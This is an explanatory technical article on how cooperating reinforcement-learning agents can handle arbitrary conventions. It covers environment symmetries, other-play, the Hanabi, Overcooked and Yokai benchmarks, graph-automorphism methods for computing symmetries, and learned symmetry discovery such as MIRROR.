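# How cooperating agents can learn which environment symmetries are arbitrary

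## What makes a label arbitrary, and why do separately trained agents fail because of it?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In a cooperative task, they all earn the same reward. They usually train by playing with copies of themselves. Agents that learn this way often do very well together but badly with agents from other training runs, even when those agents learned the same task by the same method.

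Much of the failure of separately trained agents to cooperate comes from conventions. Driving on the left, for example, works as long as everybody does it, but driving on the right would work equally well. Agents learn one such convention or another by chance, so two training runs can produce different ones. One line of research addresses this using the symmetries of an environment, which are ways of swapping labels (colours, signals, directions) that leave the task unchanged. An agent that knows which labels are interchangeable can avoid basing a convention on them, but so far a person has usually had to supply that knowledge.

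### A game with two conventions

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows the failure in a very small game. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, without talking, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Player 2 takes action 1 | Player 2 takes action 2 | Player 2 takes action 3 |
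|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Player 1 takes action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1 takes action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one training run ends with both players always taking action 1, which earns them 2, the most the game offers. Another run starts from different random numbers and ends with both players always taking action 2, which also earns 2. If a player from the first run is paired with a player from the second, they earn −2 every time, the worst result in the table.

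Neither run made a mistake, because nothing in the table favours action 1 over action 2. In a large population of runs, about half should end up in each convention. Two players from different runs then agree half the time and clash half the time, so their average score is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. Action 3 scores 1 whatever the partner does, so it is the better choice with a stranger. But training that rewards a player only for its results with its own partner gives it no reason to choose action 3, because the two can score 2 by agreeing on action 1 or action 2.

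*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with robots on a collision course. Each robot can swerve left, swerve right or slow down, and slowing down corresponds to action 3. Robots from the same training run learn to swerve to matching sides, but robots from different runs crash half the time.

### When a relabeling changes nothing

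The standard model of such tasks is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a set of states, and for each agent a set of actions and a set of observations. Its rules fix the following:

- the probability $b_0(s)$ that an episode starts in state $s$;
- the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that the joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$ of the $n$ agents leads from state $s$ to state $s'$;
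- the observation $U^i(s)$ that agent $i$ receives in state $s$;
- the reward $R(s', s, a)$, which all agents share.

A horizon sets the number of steps, and a discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. No agent sees the state directly. Agent $i$ has only its local history $\tau^i_t = (o^i_0, a^i_0, \dots, a^i_{t-1}, o^i_t)$, which records its observations and actions up to step $t$. Its policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)$ gives the probability of each action after each local history, and the agents' policies together form a joint policy $\pi$. The matrix game is about the simplest case, with one round, one starting state and nothing to observe, so each player's policy is three probabilities.

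A relabeling $\phi$ is a one-to-one renaming of the states, of each agent's actions and of each agent's observations. It is an environment symmetry if the rules look the same after the renaming:

$$T(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = T(s' \mid s, a)$$

$$U(\phi(s)) = \phi(U(s))$$

$$R(\phi(s'), \phi(s), \phi(a)) = R(s', s, a)$$

The first equation requires that renamed actions in a renamed state lead to the renamed next state with the same probability as before the renaming. The second requires that agents in the renamed state see the renamed observations, and the third that rewards stay the same. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) state these conditions in a slightly different form that allows random observations. Forkel and colleagues and Treutlein and colleagues add a condition on the start, $b_0(\phi(s)) = b_0(s)$, so that a symmetry cannot swap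 a common starting state with a rare one.

In the matrix game, only the reward equation rules out any relabelings. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to rename the three actions of both players. Action 3 must keep its name because only its row and column contain all 1s. Swapping actions 1 and 2 for only one player would turn a payoff of 2 into −2. The two remaining relabelings are the one that changes no names and the one that swaps actions 1 and 2 for both players.

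In another of Forkel and colleagues' examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog with equal probability. She can send Bob the signal "on" or "off" with no penalty, show him the animal for a penalty of 3, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Bob earns 10 for naming the right animal, loses 10 for naming the wrong one, and earns 1 for declining to guess. If we swap "cat" and "dog" in the states, in what each player sees and in Bob's guesses, but leave the signals alone, every equation still holds. But the swap turns the convention "on means cat" into "on means dog". The players earn 10 if they both use the same convention and −10 if they use different ones. Showing the animal earns 7 and requires no agreement about signals.

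A symmetry group is a set of relabelings that contains the identity (the relabeling that changes nothing), the reverse of each member, and the result of applying one member after another. In the matrix game, the group consists of the identity and the swap, and doing the swap twice gives the identity.

A symmetry acts on policies as well as on rules, according to $\phi(\pi^i)(a^i \mid \tau^i) = \pi^i(\phi^{-1}(a^i) \mid \phi^{-1}(\tau^i))$. The new policy does under the new names what the old policy did under the old ones. Policies that the group turns into one another form an equivalence class. For example, "both always take action 1" and "both always take action 2" make up one class, and "both always take action 3" is a class by itself. A policy is equivariant if every symmetry in the group leaves it unchanged. The swap turns the probabilities $(p_1, p_2, p_3)$ into $(p_2, p_1, p_3)$, so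 a player's policy in the matrix game is equivariant exactly when $p_1 = p_2$.

Equivariance does not guarantee good play. Two players who each toss a coin to choose between actions 1 and 2 have equivariant policies but earn 0 on average.

Here, a label is arbitrary when some environment symmetry exchanges it for another. Arbitrariness therefore depends on how the task is described. Two people might both choose action 1 because it comes first, but Treutlein and colleagues exclude such cues from the problem they study. Their example is the puzzle of where to meet a friend lost in New York, which people can solve because the places mean something to them outside the puzzle. A Dec-POMDP contains no such meanings, so agents that share only its rules have to coordinate without them.

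### Self-play, cross-play and other-play

The self-play return $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward when agents that trained together play together. The cross-play return measures how agents do with partners from another run. For a joint policy $\pi$ from one run and a joint policy $\rho$ from another, in a two-player task, it is

$$XP(\pi, \rho) = \frac{J(\pi^1, \rho^2) + J(\rho^1, \pi^2)}{2},$$

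where the letter says which run a player comes from and the number says which seat it takes. The formula averages over the two ways of mixing the pairs. For the two conventions of the matrix game, self-play gives 2 and cross-play gives −2.

Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination by asking which learning rule designers should agree on when they cannot compare the policies it produces. For example, several firms might build self-driving cars that will meet in traffic situations nobody has listed in advance. A good rule produces agents that cooperate the first time they meet, so the natural test is cross-play between agents from separate training runs.

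Their own answer was other-play. It keeps self-play's method of training against a copy, but relabels the copy at random with a symmetry from the group $\Phi$:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}$ denotes the average over all symmetries in the group, weighted equally. The matrix game has only two symmetries.

| Joint policy | Return with the partner unchanged | Return with the partner's actions 1 and 2 swapped | Other-play objective |
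|---|---|---|---|
| Both always take action 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Both always take action 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Both always take action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either of the first two policies scores higher under self-play, and the third scores higher under other-play. Other-play requires only a small change to training. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent and uses it to relabel the environment that agent sees. A habit such as "always take action 1" then no longer helps the agents coordinate, since one agent's action 1 may be the other's action 2.

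Other-play does not always single out one policy. Let $x$ be the probability that player 1 takes one of the two risky actions, choosing between them by coin toss, and let $y$ be the same for player 2. The expected return is $1 - xy$, so the pair gets the maximum return of 1 as long as one player is always cautious. One training run might produce a cautious player 1 and a coin-tossing player 2, and another run the reverse. If the two coin-tossers are then paired, they average 0. Treutlein and colleagues use a more general definition in which a symmetry may also exchange the players, which removes this tie but not all ties. In a two-round game they devised, players who happen to match in the first round can either both repeat their action or both switch, and these two conventions are equally good but incompatible.

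Some tasks also lack a safe option. In an example from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), two players must pick the same card out of five. Agents in one training run learn to always pick green, while those in another learn to always pick purple. Other-play removes both habits without replacing them, so players with no further signal match one time in five. Benintendi and colleagues propose letting each agent observe where its partner is directing its attention.

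### Three games for measuring the failure

Researchers have mostly measured these effects in three games.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. They help one another build five stacks in order, using a limited supply of hints, each about a colour or a number. The maximum score is 25. Under the rules described in *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), each of the five colours has the same ten cards, so all 5! = 120 permutations of the colours are environment symmetries.

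Separately trained agents can fail almost completely when paired in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for the game, varying the random seed and, in some runs, the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners (self-play) and 2.52 with one another (cross-play). Other-play over the colour permutations raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93. With an extra training task added to both versions, the cross-play score was 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. In a small trial, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

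That first other-play result still leaves a gap of more than 8 points, and the cause is unclear. Hu and colleagues observed that their implementation still allowed some secret conventions, such as using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein and colleagues suspect that ties between equally good other-play policies partly explain the gap. Later methods have nearly closed it in Hanabi, which makes the game less useful for telling new methods apart.

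*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) adapted Overcooked from a video game. Cooks in a small grid kitchen share a reward for every dish they deliver, and they can all see the whole kitchen. A newer version, OvercookedV2, limits what each cook can see and can hide the recipe from one of them.

In Overcooked, a gap between self-play and cross-play performance does not prove that the agents' conventions clashed. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suggest in *OvercookedV2* that an agent may instead fail because a partner from another run moves slightly differently and leads it into situations it never met in training. To test this, they collected situations that arise when agents from different runs play together and used them as starting points for further self-play. No agent trained with a partner from another run, so the runs had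 no chance to develop a shared convention.

| Kitchen layout | Self-play and cross-play, ordinary training | Self-play and cross-play, with added starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 and 138 | 200 and 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 and 59 | 184 and 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 and 96 | 269 and 198 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations explain most of the failure in Overcooked. That fits Forced Coordination very well but Coordination Ring less well, since 71 of the original 118 points of difference remain there. Either way, an improvement in Overcooked cross-play is weak evidence that a method has dealt with arbitrary labels.

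Yokai is a cooperative game with face-down cards on a grid. On each turn a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and then turns over or places a hint card. The team wins if every colour ends up in one connected cluster. Players can stop early for a much higher score, but they lose everything if the clusters are wrong. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a test for learning agents in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*. They identify two families of symmetry, permutations of the colours and quarter-turns of the grid. The nine-card version has three colours, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 relabelings.

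Researchers have also used Yokai to test cross-play as a measure. Zero-shot coordination is about designers who write their own programs, yet nearly all published cross-play scores come from one program run with different random seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 variants of other-play for Yokai, with different network designs and training settings, and kept the 11 whose agents played competently. Agents from the same variant scored 4.89 in cross-play and agents from different variants scored 4.85, which is no meaningful difference. This is reassuring for other-play in one game, but a single team wrote all the variants, and separate teams working from a written description would probably write programs that differ more.

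### The missing list

Other-play needs the group $\Phi$ before training starts. Hu and colleagues assume that the symmetries "are given to the algorithm" and leave discovering them to future work as "another optimization problem". A year later, in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) made the stronger claim that learning the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is hard in general. They credit this point to the inventors of other-play, and the attribution is credible because Jakob Foerster is an author of both papers. Benintendi and colleagues still list knowing the symmetries in advance as a condition of other-play in October 2026.

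The symmetries are easy to list for Hanabi, because the rules make it clear that the colours are interchangeable. In Yokai it is easy to miss some, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues measured the effect in the two-player, nine-card game. Ordinary self-play training gave a cross-play score of 1.6. Other-play with the colour permutations alone raised it only to 2.1, although those agents scored 7.6 with their own partners. Adding the quarter-turns of the grid raised cross-play to 4.8, and the quarter-turns without the colours did just as well. Apparently most of the harmful conventions concerned where things go on the grid, whereas someone used to Hanabi would naturally have started with the colours. Even with both families of symmetries included, agents scored higher with their own partners (6.6) than in cross-play (4.8). Ruhdorfer and colleagues consider a complete list generally unattainable in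 complex environments.

An agent without a list of symmetries could try to find the relabelings that change nothing. In the matrix game, it would have to compare the payoff when both players choose action 1 with the payoff when both choose action 2, and so on through the table. But once both players have settled on action 1, the agent sees only that cell of the table and gets no evidence about action 2. The search may not have to be complete, though. Bullard and colleagues argue that only the symmetries that produce equally good but incompatible policies matter for coordination. The agent could also use the looser definition in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), which requires a relabeling to preserve the expected return but not every rule.

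Agents may be able to act so that the arbitrary labels make no difference without first identifying which labels are arbitrary. Any training method that brings both players to action 3 has solved the matrix game, even if it never represents the swap of actions 1 and 2.

The agent must also notice when a label does matter. Suppose the reward for both taking action 2 were 2.1 instead of 2. Swapping actions 1 and 2 would then change the rewards, and two strangers who both knew the table could settle on action 2 without communicating, because it would be the single best joint choice. Players who still treated actions 1 and 2 as interchangeable would take action 3 and earn 1 instead of 2.1 in every game. The ten-lever game of Hu and colleagues depends on a similar difference, because one lever gives a slightly smaller reward than the other nine.

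## Can symmetries be computed from the rules or learned from recorded experience?

An agent that has the complete rules of a task can, in principle, compute its symmetries. This can be done by solving an old problem, finding the automorphisms of a graph. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some of them. An automorphism rearranges the vertices so that the same pairs have edges between them as before. If the vertices have colours, an automorphism may move a vertex only to a place of the same colour. These colours are mathematical labels, unrelated to the colours of playing cards.

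### Turning a task into a graph

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, build a graph of this sort for any game in which each player chooses once. When the players share one reward, a slightly simpler version works. Take the three-action matrix game, in which action 3 is the safe choice. Its graph has 17 vertices:

- one for each player, each in its own colour (2 vertices);
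- one for each action of each player, with an edge to that player (6 vertices);
- one for each joint choice, with edges to the two actions in it and the payoff as its colour (9 vertices).

The automorphisms of this graph are the symmetries of the game, and a program can find them without trying all 36 renamings. It first compares neighbours. Player 1's action 3 has edges to three joint choices with payoff 1, while actions 1 and 2 each have edges to joint choices with payoffs 2, −2 and 1, so action 3 must stay fixed. The program then tries moving player 1's action 1 to action 2. The joint choice (1, 1) has payoff 2, so it must move to a joint choice that also has payoff 2 and contains player 1's action 2. Only (2, 2) fits, so player 2's action 1 must also move to action 2, which completes the swap. If both players had the same colour, the program would also find that the players can be exchanged.

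The same method works for a Dec-POMDP, with more vertices. The graph has a vertex for each state, action and observation, and one for each possible step, which consists of a state, a joint action and a next state. The colour of a step records its probability and reward. Edges connect the step to the states and actions involved, with different labels for the state before and the state after. Each state also has edges to the observations it produces and a colour for its starting probability. The automorphisms of this graph are the environment symmetries. Wang and Lawry (2026) recount in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* that Kang and Kim used graph automorphisms in this way to study partially observable tasks and games.

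### How hard is the computation?

*On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008) shows that, for a single agent that sees the whole state, finding the symmetries is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices. A fast method for either problem would give a fast method for the other.

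Their relabelings are more flexible than the ones used for Dec-POMDPs here, because an action's new name may depend on the state. "Up" in one square of a grid can correspond to "right" in another. With $k$ actions and $n$ states there are $(k!)^n$ ways to choose such names, so the algorithm leaves the names out at first:

1. For each pair of states $u$ and $v$, list the probability that each action leads from $u$ to $v$, and list the rewards.
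2. Sort both lists, which removes the names of the actions.
3. Turn the sorted lists into a single weight on an edge from $u$ to $v$.
4. Run a graph solver, which returns generators, a small set of automorphisms that produce all the others in combination.
5. For each generator, work out which renamings of the actions in each state agree with every edge.

All steps except step 4 take polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the task's size. Conversely, any weighted graph can be treated as a simple decision process, so a fast way to find symmetries would also solve the graph problem.

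Sorting loses some information. Suppose that action $a$ leads from $u$ to $v_1$ or $v_3$, and action $b$ leads from $u$ to $v_2$ or $v_4$, each with probability ½. If the four destinations are otherwise alike, their sorted lists are identical, so the graph has an automorphism that exchanges only $v_1$ and $v_2$, but no renaming of $a$ and $b$ makes this exchange a true symmetry. If the solver returns it as a generator, step 5 has to discard it, and the remaining generators may not produce every true symmetry. A graph with a separate vertex for each state–action pair avoids the problem, so the hardness result does not depend on this shortcut.

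Narayanamurthy and Ravindran ran the method with nauty, a standard program for finding graph automorphisms. One test was a small soccer game on a grid, in which an attacker tries to get past a randomly moving defender. The program did not find the expected symmetry about the line through the middle of the goal, because when the attacker runs into the defender, the game resets to one fixed starting position that is not its own mirror image. After the researchers changed the reset to choose equally between that position and its reflection, the program found the symmetry. It also found symmetries they had not thought of. For example, moving into a wall has the same effect as standing still.

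These tasks were tiny by the standards of coordination research. The soccer game reached nauty's size limit on an 11-by-10 grid, which has 11,990 states. In a simpler grid task, merging equivalent states made planning faster, but finding the symmetries used up almost half of the time saved.

Finding symmetries remains difficult even when each player moves only once. For any graph, we can define a game in which two players each name a vertex and share a reward of 2 for naming the same vertex, 1 for naming neighbours and 0 otherwise. Renaming the players' moves preserves these rewards exactly when both players use the same automorphism of the graph. Tewolde and colleagues used a construction of this kind to prove that finding all the symmetries of a game is equivalent to graph isomorphism, even for two players with a shared reward.

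They also found that if the number of actions per player stays below a fixed limit, a program can find all the symmetries in polynomial time, however many players there are. Their general algorithm takes time exponential in the total number of actions, but under this limit the payoff table also grows exponentially with the number of players, so the running time is polynomial in the size of that table. Symmetries that swap players without renaming actions are also easy to find, as are duplicate actions of a single player.

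### Is it NP-hard?

Bullard and colleagues state that discovering the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is NP-hard in general, because the symmetries correspond to graph automorphisms. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. The symmetries do correspond to graph automorphisms, but this is evidence against NP-hardness.

Nobody has shown that graph isomorphism is NP-hard, and there are strong reasons to doubt that it is. In 2016 László Babai published an algorithm for it that runs in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. If the problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a quasipolynomial algorithm, which few complexity theorists expect. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, November 2026) gives an algorithm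 that takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$ for graphs with $n$ vertices, improving on the best earlier explicit bound of $\exp(O((\log n)^3))$. The algorithm also returns generators for all the automorphisms, which is the output needed in a search for symmetries.

The claim is therefore almost certainly false for a task whose states and probabilities are written out in full. It probably comes from a 1981 paper by Anna Lubiw, which Bullard and colleagues cite. That paper proves NP-completeness for a different problem, deciding whether a graph has an automorphism that moves every vertex. An environment symmetry doesn't have to move everything. For example, the useful swap in the matrix game leaves action 3 unchanged.

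A quasipolynomial bound does not guarantee speed. Ignoring constants, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ for a graph of 1,000 vertices. But that bound is for the worst case. *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) describes graph isomorphism as easy in practice with software such as nauty, and polynomial-time methods handle almost all random graphs. The hard cases are graphs with large sets of vertices that the program cannot tell apart by comparing their neighbours.

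For a game like Hanabi, the size of the graph is a bigger obstacle than the theory. All these running times depend on the size of the graph, which is enormous even though the rulebook is short. Each of the five colours has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5, so the deck alone can be in about $10^{56}$ distinguishable orders, and no computer could store a vertex for each.

One could skip the graph and test permutations of the actions directly. Two-player Hanabi has 20 actions: playing or discarding any of five cards, and hinting at any of five colours or five numbers. These actions have $20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$ permutations, compared with 120 for the colours. A program testing a million permutations a second would need about 77,000 years to test them all, and it would also have to find a matching renaming of the observations for each one. The wording of the rules makes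 the colour symmetries obvious to a person, but a blind search cannot use it.

### Learning a symmetry from samples

An agent that learns from experience has records rather than a table of rules. It could estimate the probabilities from those records and build the graph from the estimates, but exact matching fails when the estimates are noisy. Suppose two levers each pay out half the time and the agent pulls each one 1,000 times. The chance that both pay out the same number of times is below 2 percent. Otherwise the estimated probabilities differ, so the levers get different colours and the graph no longer has the symmetry. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran left approximate symmetries to future work, as did Tewolde and colleagues.

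Adversarial symmetry discovery replaces exact matching with a contest between two learning systems. A generator transforms recorded samples, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the originals. Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator applies its current transformation to a batch of real samples.
2. The discriminator receives real and transformed samples and adjusts itself to give the real ones higher scores.
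3. The generator adjusts its transformation so that its samples get higher scores.
4. A penalty discourages the generator from leaving samples as they were.

Suppose the samples are points spread evenly around a circle. If the generator stretches the circle into an oval, the discriminator soon learns to identify points off the circle as fakes. If the generator rotates the circle, the new points have the same distribution as the old ones, and the discriminator can do no better than guess. The same is true if the generator changes nothing, but the penalty in step 4 rules out that trivial answer.

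LieGAN, which Jianke Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, used this contest to find continuous symmetries that act on data through matrices, such as rotations. Many symmetries of images have no simple formula in terms of pixels. To learn these, Yang and colleagues introduced LaLiGAN in 2024, which encodes the data in a learned space where a matrix can carry out the transformation, then decodes the result.

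For control tasks, researchers often still write out the transformations by hand. *Reflex*, by Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a cart balancing a pole, where a reflection reverses the signs of the pole's angle and angular velocity, the cart's velocity and the force on the cart. The paper uses a separate rule for each type of quantity, since a reflection affects a velocity differently from a temperature. Writing the rules by hand is practical when the agent receives a list of physical measurements. It is much harder when the agent sees the scene through a camera mounted at an angle, because turning an object on the table does not simply rotate the image.

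### MIRROR

*MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial discovery to robots that see through such a camera. It aims to learn how a rotation in the plane of the table changes the picture and the robot's command together. For example, if a drawer faces another way, the robot has to pull in another direction.

Each data point is a tuple $(o, a, o', r)$ of an observation, an action, the next observation and the reward. The first network compresses each picture into a code of 16 numbers, turning $o$ and $o'$ into $z$ and $z'$. This network then stays fixed. Two more encoders map the codes and the actions into spaces where a rotation $g$ acts through a fixed matrix, which rotates some pairs of coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. Decoders then convert the results back into picture codes and robot commands.

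The same rotation $g$ transforms both observations and the action, while the reward stays the same. For a tuple $t = (z, a, z', r)$, the result is written $\Phi(g, t)$. The discriminator compares whole tuples, which prevents the method from transforming pictures and commands independently. If the drawer were rotated but the pull were not, the picture and the command would each be plausible, but the next picture would not show the drawer opening.

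Passing this test does not guarantee that the learned transformations combine like rotations, so MIRROR adds three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Phi(e, t) - t \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Phi(g_2, \Phi(g_1, t)) - \Phi(g_2 g_1, t) \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Phi(g^{-1}, \Phi(g, t)) - t \rVert^2$$

The identity loss penalises any change when the rotation is zero (written $e$). The composition loss requires two rotations in a row to match the single rotation that combines them, and the inverse loss requires a rotation followed by its reverse to restore the original. The composition condition does not follow from the other two. Liu and colleagues show this with a counterexample in which a rotation by angle $\theta$ adds $\sin\theta$ to a number. A rotation of zero adds nothing, and opposite rotations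 cancel, but two quarter-turns add 2 in total while a half-turn adds 0. A further loss, weighted a tenth as much as the others, penalises transformed picture codes that stay too close to the originals.

The four simulated tasks were opening a drawer, closing a drawer, dropping a cube into a pot and lifting a hammer. For each task, a scripted controller collected 100,000 tuples for training and 10,000 for evaluation. Liu and colleagues compared MIRROR with two earlier approaches, SymGAN and LaLiGAN, adapted to the same data. SymGAN uses only the adversarial contest, and LaLiGAN adds the identity loss. They also removed MIRROR's losses one at a time. The table gives average errors over the four tasks, and lower is better.

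| Method | Mismatch with real data | Identity error | Composition error | Inverse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 0.157 | 0.317 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| SymGAN | 0.237 | 1.954 | 1.994 | 1.198 |
| LaLiGAN | 0.329 | 0.296 | 1.838 | 1.476 |
| MIRROR without adversarial matching | 1.701 | 0.156 | 3.394 | 5.131 |
| MIRROR without identity loss | 0.162 | 0.483 | 0.818 | 0.814 |
| MIRROR without composition loss | 0.174 | 0.325 | 1.134 | 0.788 |
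| MIRROR without inverse loss | 0.164 | 0.337 | 0.813 | 0.826 |

Adversarial matching is the most important component, since the transformed tuples no longer resemble the data without it. LaLiGAN's results show why the composition loss is useful. LaLiGAN has a slightly lower identity error than MIRROR but more than twice the composition error. The learned transformations are still approximate, and MIRROR's internal angle may differ from the angle by which the scene appears to turn.

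Liu and colleagues then used the transformations to train robots by imitation. The robot predicts an action for each of 16 rotated versions of what it sees, then rotates the actions back and averages them. The average success rate rose from 80.48% with ordinary imitation to 85.12%.

| Task | Ordinary imitation | Imitation with MIRROR |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer opening | 71.4% | 71.7% |
| Drawer closing | 88.1% | 89.8% |
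| Cube dropping | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Hammer lifting | 81.8% | 88.7% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the cube and hammer tasks. The differences for the drawers are smaller than the variation between training runs. Among the other symmetries tested, a hand-designed version averaged 79.3%, LaLiGAN 71.2% and SymGAN 71.0%, all below ordinary imitation, so averaging over inaccurate symmetries was worse than using none. Liu and colleagues also repeated the training with simulated height maps and object outlines in place of colour pictures, then moved the policy to a real robot arm without further training. It succeeded in 57 of 80 trials, including 19 of 20 for closing the drawer but only 9 of 20 for the cube.

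### What MIRROR is not asked to find

MIRROR learns how rotations in the plane act on pictures and commands, but someone must specify before training that rotations are the symmetry group to look for. Liu and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, since the shape of a task usually makes the group obvious.

That is reasonable for a robot at a table, but less so for arbitrary conventions. The equivalent in Hanabi would be to tell an agent that five things are interchangeable and let it work out which hints and which parts of its observations refer to them. This would be useful, but people would still have to identify the symmetries, which is where they make mistakes. In Yokai, for example, they might overlook the quarter-turns of the grid.

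Some methods need even more information in advance. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (Angelotti, 2021) starts with a transformation that an expert suspects is a symmetry. It then checks the transformation against a fixed set of recorded transitions using density estimation, which models how likely different data points are. This avoids searching an enormous space of transformations, but the check can only confirm or reject what the expert proposed.

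The robot tasks also gave MIRROR unusually detailed rewards. Each step came with four or six separate numbers, covering things like the distance to the handle and how far the drawer was open, so two situations with matching rewards were likely to be similar in other ways. A single team score in a coordination game provides much less information for matching situations.

### The effect of who collected the data

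Even when a symmetry is perfect, the records may not look symmetric. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor and can go left or right. Either direction gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so left and right are equivalent. But the program that collected the data went left 90% of the time.

| Recorded step | Share of the real data | Share after swapping left and right |
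|---|---|---|
| Left, reward 1 | 72% | 8% |
| Left, reward 0 | 18% | 2% |
| Right, reward 1 | 8% | 72% |
| Right, reward 0 | 2% | 18% |

The discriminator can correctly classify 90% of an equal mixture of real and transformed steps by labeling every step to the left as real and every step to the right as transformed. Training against it therefore pushes the generator away from a true symmetry. Leaving everything unchanged would match the data perfectly, but the generator is penalized for doing so.

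The cause is easiest to see by splitting the probability of a tuple into three parts:

$$p(o, a, o', r) = d(o)\,\beta(a \mid o)\,P(o', r \mid o, a)$$

Here $d(o)$ is how often the observation $o$ occurs in the data, $\beta(a \mid o)$ is how often the data-collecting policy chose action $a$ after seeing $o$, and $P(o', r \mid o, a)$ is the probability that $o'$ and $r$ followed. In the corridor, the symmetry concerns only $P(o', r \mid o, a)$. Matching whole tuples mixes this symmetry with the habits of whoever collected the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry of the data depends on both the task and how the data were collected.

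The fix is to compare outcomes conditional on the action. In 1,000 recorded steps, the agent would typically go left 900 times and earn the reward 720 times, a rate of 0.8. It would go right 100 times and earn the reward 80 times, which is also a rate of 0.8, so the swap passes. Tuple matching would give the same result if each sample were weighted by $1/\beta(a \mid o)$. The 900 steps to the left would then count as 900 / 0.9 = 1,000, and the 100 to the right as 100 / 0.1 = 1,000.

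Neither approach can make up for missing data. With only 100 steps to the right, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 0.04, so a real difference of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed. If the agent never went right, there would be nothing to compare. Liu and colleagues warn that MIRROR may similarly learn to change nothing if every recorded scene faces the same way. Their scripted controller moved relative to the drawer or cube, so its commands turned with the object. That probably made their data much better suited to tuple matching than the corridor data were.

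Partial observability can also make equivalent actions look different in recorded data. Suppose a hidden switch determines whether moves succeed, and the program that collected the data moved right only after a failure. Moves to the right would then fail more often in the records, even if direction made no difference. When there is only one agent, conditioning on its whole history instead of its latest observation removes this bias.

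### Records made by several agents

With several agents, even the whole history is not enough to predict what an agent will see next, because that also depends on its partners' policies. Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022) point out in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* that two Hanabi agents with different conventions can draw different conclusions from the same hint. Records of what happened after a hint therefore reflect the agents' conventions as well as the rules of the game.

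The game in which Alice signals an animal to Bob shows how this can hide a symmetry. Suppose the two have settled on using "on" for cat and "off" for dog. In every episode Bob records, he either sees "on", guesses cat and earns 10, or sees "off", guesses dog and earns 10. Swapping "on" and "off" is an environment symmetry, since the signals have no built-in meaning. But the swap turns the first kind of episode into one in which Bob sees "off", guesses cat and earns 10, whereas with this Alice he would lose 10. The swap therefore doesn't look like a symmetry to Bob, even when he compares outcomes conditional on his own observation and action.

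Swapping the signals and the animals at the same time is another symmetry that passes, because it turns each kind of episode into the other and leaves Bob's records unchanged. But this relabeling turns "on means cat" into "off means dog", which is the same convention. It is useless for other-play, because a partner relabeled in this way would behave exactly as before.

This is a general problem with data from one pair of trained agents. An environment symmetry preserves the distribution of the records if it leaves the pair's joint policy unchanged. A symmetry that turns their convention into an incompatible one usually changes that distribution, so a method that finds symmetries by matching the distribution will tend to reject the ones that zero-shot coordination needs.

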